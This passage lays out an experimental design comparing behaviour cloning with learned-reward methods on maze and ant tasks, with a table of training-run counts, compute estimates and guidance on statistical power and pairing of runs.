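The following design includes all of these controls for two tasks, such as the maze and the ant. Each task has five source environments for demonstrations, one environment for tuning and four for testing. The experimenter draws 20 sets of demonstrations from one source environment and 20 from all five, all the same size, then trains every method once on each relevant set so that runs can be paired when comparing methods.

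Each condition gets 25 configurations, with three runs of each. The experimenter chooses among them by true return in the tuning environment, never in the test environments. Selecting by true return may produce higher scores than a practitioner could expect.

The table shows the number of training runs for one task. A reward learner needs two runs per configuration during tuning, one to learn the reward and one to retrain a policy on it.

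| Condition | Tuning | Final runs on the source environments | Final runs in the four test environments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, one source | 75 | 20 | 0 | 95 |
| BC, five sources | 75 | 20 | 0 | 95 |
| BC from five sources, fine-tuned on five new demonstrations | 75 | 0 | 80 | 155 |
| Learned reward, one source | 150 | 20 | 80 | 250 |
| Learned reward, five sources | 150 | 20 | 80 | 250 |
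| Constant reward | 75 | 0 | 80 | 155 |
| True reward | 75 | 0 | 80 | 155 |
| All conditions | 675 | 80 | 400 | 1,155 |

Two tasks require 2,310 runs, about a sixth of the number in Hussenot and colleagues' study. Of these, 1,620 use reinforcement learning for a million environment steps each, or about 1.6 billion steps in total. The other 690 train BC policies with supervised learning, which takes much less compute.

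With 20 runs per condition and a standard deviation of 0.2, the experimenter can detect a gap of about 0.18 in a single test environment. Testing in four environments still gives only 20 independent runs per condition, not 80, because the same 20 learned rewards are used in each. The experimenter should average each reward's four scores before comparing methods, and report each environment separately in case a method fails in only one.

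Comparing the two five-source conditions that use no new demonstrations shows how much a team gains by learning a reward and training on it. The constant-reward condition shows how much of the reward learner's score would have come from training without the learned reward. If fine-tuned BC performs as well as the learned reward, the choice between them depends on whether five demonstrations or a million steps are harder to obtain.

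A laboratory with less computing power could drop the two single-source conditions and save 690 runs across the two tasks. But it then could not tell how much of each method's success came from the variety of the demonstrations.
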